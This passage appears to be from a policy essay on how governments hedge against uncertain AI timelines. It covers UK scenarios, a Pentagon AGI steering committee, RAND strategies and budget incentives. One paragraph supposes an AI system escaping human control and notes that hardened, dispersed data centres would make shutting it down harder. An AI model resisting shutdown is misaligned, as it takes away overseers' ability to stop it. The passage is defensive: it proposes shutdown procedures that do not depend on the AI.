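| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is limited, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Growth is modest, many people lose jobs, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, workers adapt, and international standards keep most systems secure |
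| Transformation Economy | The same | Job losses are widespread, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Growth is substantial, but countries race and misaligned AI poses severe risks |

Officials wrote the first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

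The Government Office for Science wants departments to use the new scenarios as a shared starting point. A policy team should ask how its policy would perform in each one and how it might need to change. To use invented numbers, suppose a department plans to retrain 50,000 people a year. That may be more than enough in the Slow Burn scenario and far too little in Transformation Economy. The department could pay for 50,000 places but build an enrolment system that can handle 500,000. The larger system would be a hedge, and officials would have learned from the scenarios why they might need it.

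The scenarios do not help the department decide how much to pay for the larger system, because the Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely they are. It reasoned that more data and calculation cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. But a department that spends nothing on Take-Off is in effect treating it as too improbable or too hard to prepare for, even if it never states a probability. Forecasts also differ so much that the most extreme British scenario is unlikely on Ord's figures but close to what the AI Futures Project's forecasters treat as their main case.

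The scenarios do not appear to have changed any budget. The document states that it is not government policy. In the foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes that departments have used the earlier set to stress-test policies, and offers them help in applying the new one. Stress-testing can improve a policy, but the department must still find the money for any changes it decides to make.

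Such documents also go out of date quickly. The government wrote the first scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them 14 months later. According to METR figures in the new edition, the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

In December 2025, the U.S. Congress passed a law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, that orders the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must prepare the department for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI.

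DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the committee's planned members as "top brass". Its leaders are the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the deputy to the country's most senior military officer. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and the official who oversees the department's budget, so on paper the group could turn a forecast into spending. Congress told the committee to study how AI might develop "across multiple time horizons", work out how to defend against adversaries who use it, and estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the department will need.

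The committee may never have met. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the department had set it up, and none appears to have emerged since. The committee could still be active, because the law doesn't require the department to announce its creation or its meetings. It must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, eight weeks from now, and the public will be able to read the unclassified part of that report. The committee ceases to exist on 31 December 2027.

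Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Its members already have demanding jobs, so they may delegate the work to subordinates who can write a report but cannot settle disputes between services. Even if the department set it up on time, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Similar committees have prompted the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems, but others have done little beyond the formalities.

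In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to brief congressional staff within 60 days on its plans for the committee (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks wrote that nobody knows whether AI will progress quickly or slowly, so the department should "prepare for a variety of possibilities". That is an argument for hedging, though Banks did not say what the department should give up to do it.

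A permanent office might do better than a temporary committee. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would add preparing for AGI to the duties of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. That official already has staff, and the duty would not expire at the end of 2027.

The White House has meanwhile created a task force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported in October that it has no statutory authority. It adopted its charter later that month, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The president can direct such a group quickly, but the next president can abolish it just as quickly, and a hedge against late arrival needs an institution that will outlast one administration.

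### RAND's proposals for keeping options open

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes that the United States prepare for several courses of AI development at once. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the government would develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons and make the country's AI industry harder to disrupt, but it would neither try to win the race nor restrict the pace of progress. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders.

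The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower kept enough nuclear weapons safe to retaliate after a surprise attack, so the other had little to gain from striking first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, draws on the same history for a separate proposal and states a best estimate more explicitly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. In case this is wrong, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse, hide and harden its data centres so that an attack would achieve little.

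The same measures could do harm in another scenario. If an AI system escaped human control, a government might need to shut down the computers it was running on, and dispersed, well-protected data centres would make this harder. A government could reduce this problem by requiring every protected site to have a shutdown procedure that does not depend on the AI, and by rehearsing it. Resilience also takes time to build, so a strategy meant for any course of AI development offers less protection if AI arrives within a year or two.

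RAND published a broader plan in September. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as advice to spend money now on preserving options, because nobody knows which strategy will be best. The plan lists seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a global moratorium and, if everything else fails, self-sufficient settlements protected against AI. The choice among them depends on five unknowns, such as how close dangerous AI is and whether countries can agree to restrain themselves.

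Some preparations would serve several of these strategies. Tools for detecting large AI projects abroad would help to verify a moratorium, monitor a joint project with China or enforce a ban on rivals, so they are worth funding even if the government does not yet know which of the three it would choose. Keeping both a moratorium and an all-out race open is harder, because each year of racing gives companies and rival governments more reason to refuse to stop. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks American policy currently amounts to acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

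RAND's earlier *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compared six possible national strategies and identified several "no-regret" steps that could form the foundation of a strategy. Officials can agree most easily on such steps, which are worthwhile in every future. But a government would have reason to take them even if it planned only for the future it considers most likely, so taking only these steps does not hedge against anything.

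### Plans that somebody can act on

Writing a plan takes few resources compared with carrying it out. A plan works as a hedge only if someone reads it in time and has the authority, staff and money to follow it.

Suppose two ministries each spend £1 million on scenarios for a sudden AI crisis, and one also spends £9 million a year on a 40-person team that rehearses them. If the crisis comes, the ministry with the team can respond in a day. The other has to recruit a team, which might take nine months, although its scenarios may save a few weeks of deciding whom to recruit. If the crisis lasts three months, saving those weeks won't help, because the crisis will be over before the team is ready.

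Rehearsals help show which preparations are missing. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws lessons from 26 games in which players faced profound economic disruption caused by AI. The players identified capabilities and step-by-step plans that they thought a government would need before such a shock. A list of missing capabilities is easier to fund than a general warning, though the players' opinions do not show that the preparations would work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), which came out of a forum in the US Capitol, offers policy options, but an official or a legislator likewise needs to pick one and fund it.

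By this standard, the companies' plans have an advantage over the governments'. DeepMind could monitor its own models or limit access to them without anyone's permission, and Anthropic could decide not to release one. But they cannot stop their competitors, and Shah and colleagues concede that one company's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival moves ahead. Only governments can bind all the companies, but so far they have mostly produced documents and committees.

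### Why governments leave unlikely scenarios unfunded

If officials ignore these scenarios, it does not seem to be because they consider them impossible. In a survey reported in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*), dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents were serving or had served in the US Defense Department. This does not show what most officials think, but people who give a disaster a 10% chance would normally want some preparation for it.

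Government budgets change slowly compared with AI. The Pentagon committee's report is due at the end of January 2027, and the next American budget year begins eight months later, on 1 October. A programme that the report recommends would start then, unless Congress or the Pentagon moves money sooner. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, so the money could arrive after the event it was meant to prepare for. A programme meant for a late arrival of AI, with benefits only after 2045, would need funding in about twenty annual budgets.

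Ministers also rarely stay in office long enough to benefit from preparations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending £100 million on preparation would prevent £3 billion of damage in an AI crisis that has a 10% chance of happening in the next ten years. The expected benefit to the country is £300 million, three times the cost. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, a minister who serves for two years has a 2% chance of facing the crisis. A minister who counted only what happened during those two years would see an expected benefit of £60 million and turn the programme down.

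If the crisis doesn't come, the minister may also be blamed for waste. In 2009 France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine, then cancelled more than half of them when the pandemic proved mild. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, faced years of criticism for buying too much. Voters could see the unused vaccine but not the deaths it would have prevented in a worse pandemic. Well-chosen hedges usually go unused because they cover unlikely events, so officials who expect this kind of blame will buy too few.

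### What could justify the spending

Preparations are most worth paying for when they are also useful in ordinary years. In July 2026 RAND argued that resilience to AI incidents has some value in favourable futures, where it may protect profits and competitive positions, and much more in bad ones, where it may determine whether an organisation or even a nation survives. In the invented example, £100 million of preparation is worth buying if the crisis has more than a 3.3% chance. If the same spending also prevents £60 million of ordinary damage, for example by stopping routine cyberattacks, the threshold falls to 1.3%, and the minister can point to that benefit even if no crisis comes.

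Governments also have a reason to hedge that companies lack. A company that counts only its own losses might be right to spend nothing on a scenario in which its country would lose billions. Companies cannot give themselves emergency powers or negotiate treaties, so a government that leaves this work to industry should expect nobody to do it.

A legislature can reduce both the delay and the blame by approving money in advance and releasing it only if a stated event occurs. Suppose the government spends £10 million of the £100 million now and sets aside £90 million for release when the crisis begins. At a 10% chance of a crisis, the expected cost is £19 million instead of £100 million, and no minister has to justify a large stock of unused equipment. Choosing the event is difficult, as RAND's reviewers of AGI forecasting found with automatic triggers. The government also cannot get trained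 staff or secure buildings immediately after the money is released, so the first £10 million should pay for the preparations that take longest.
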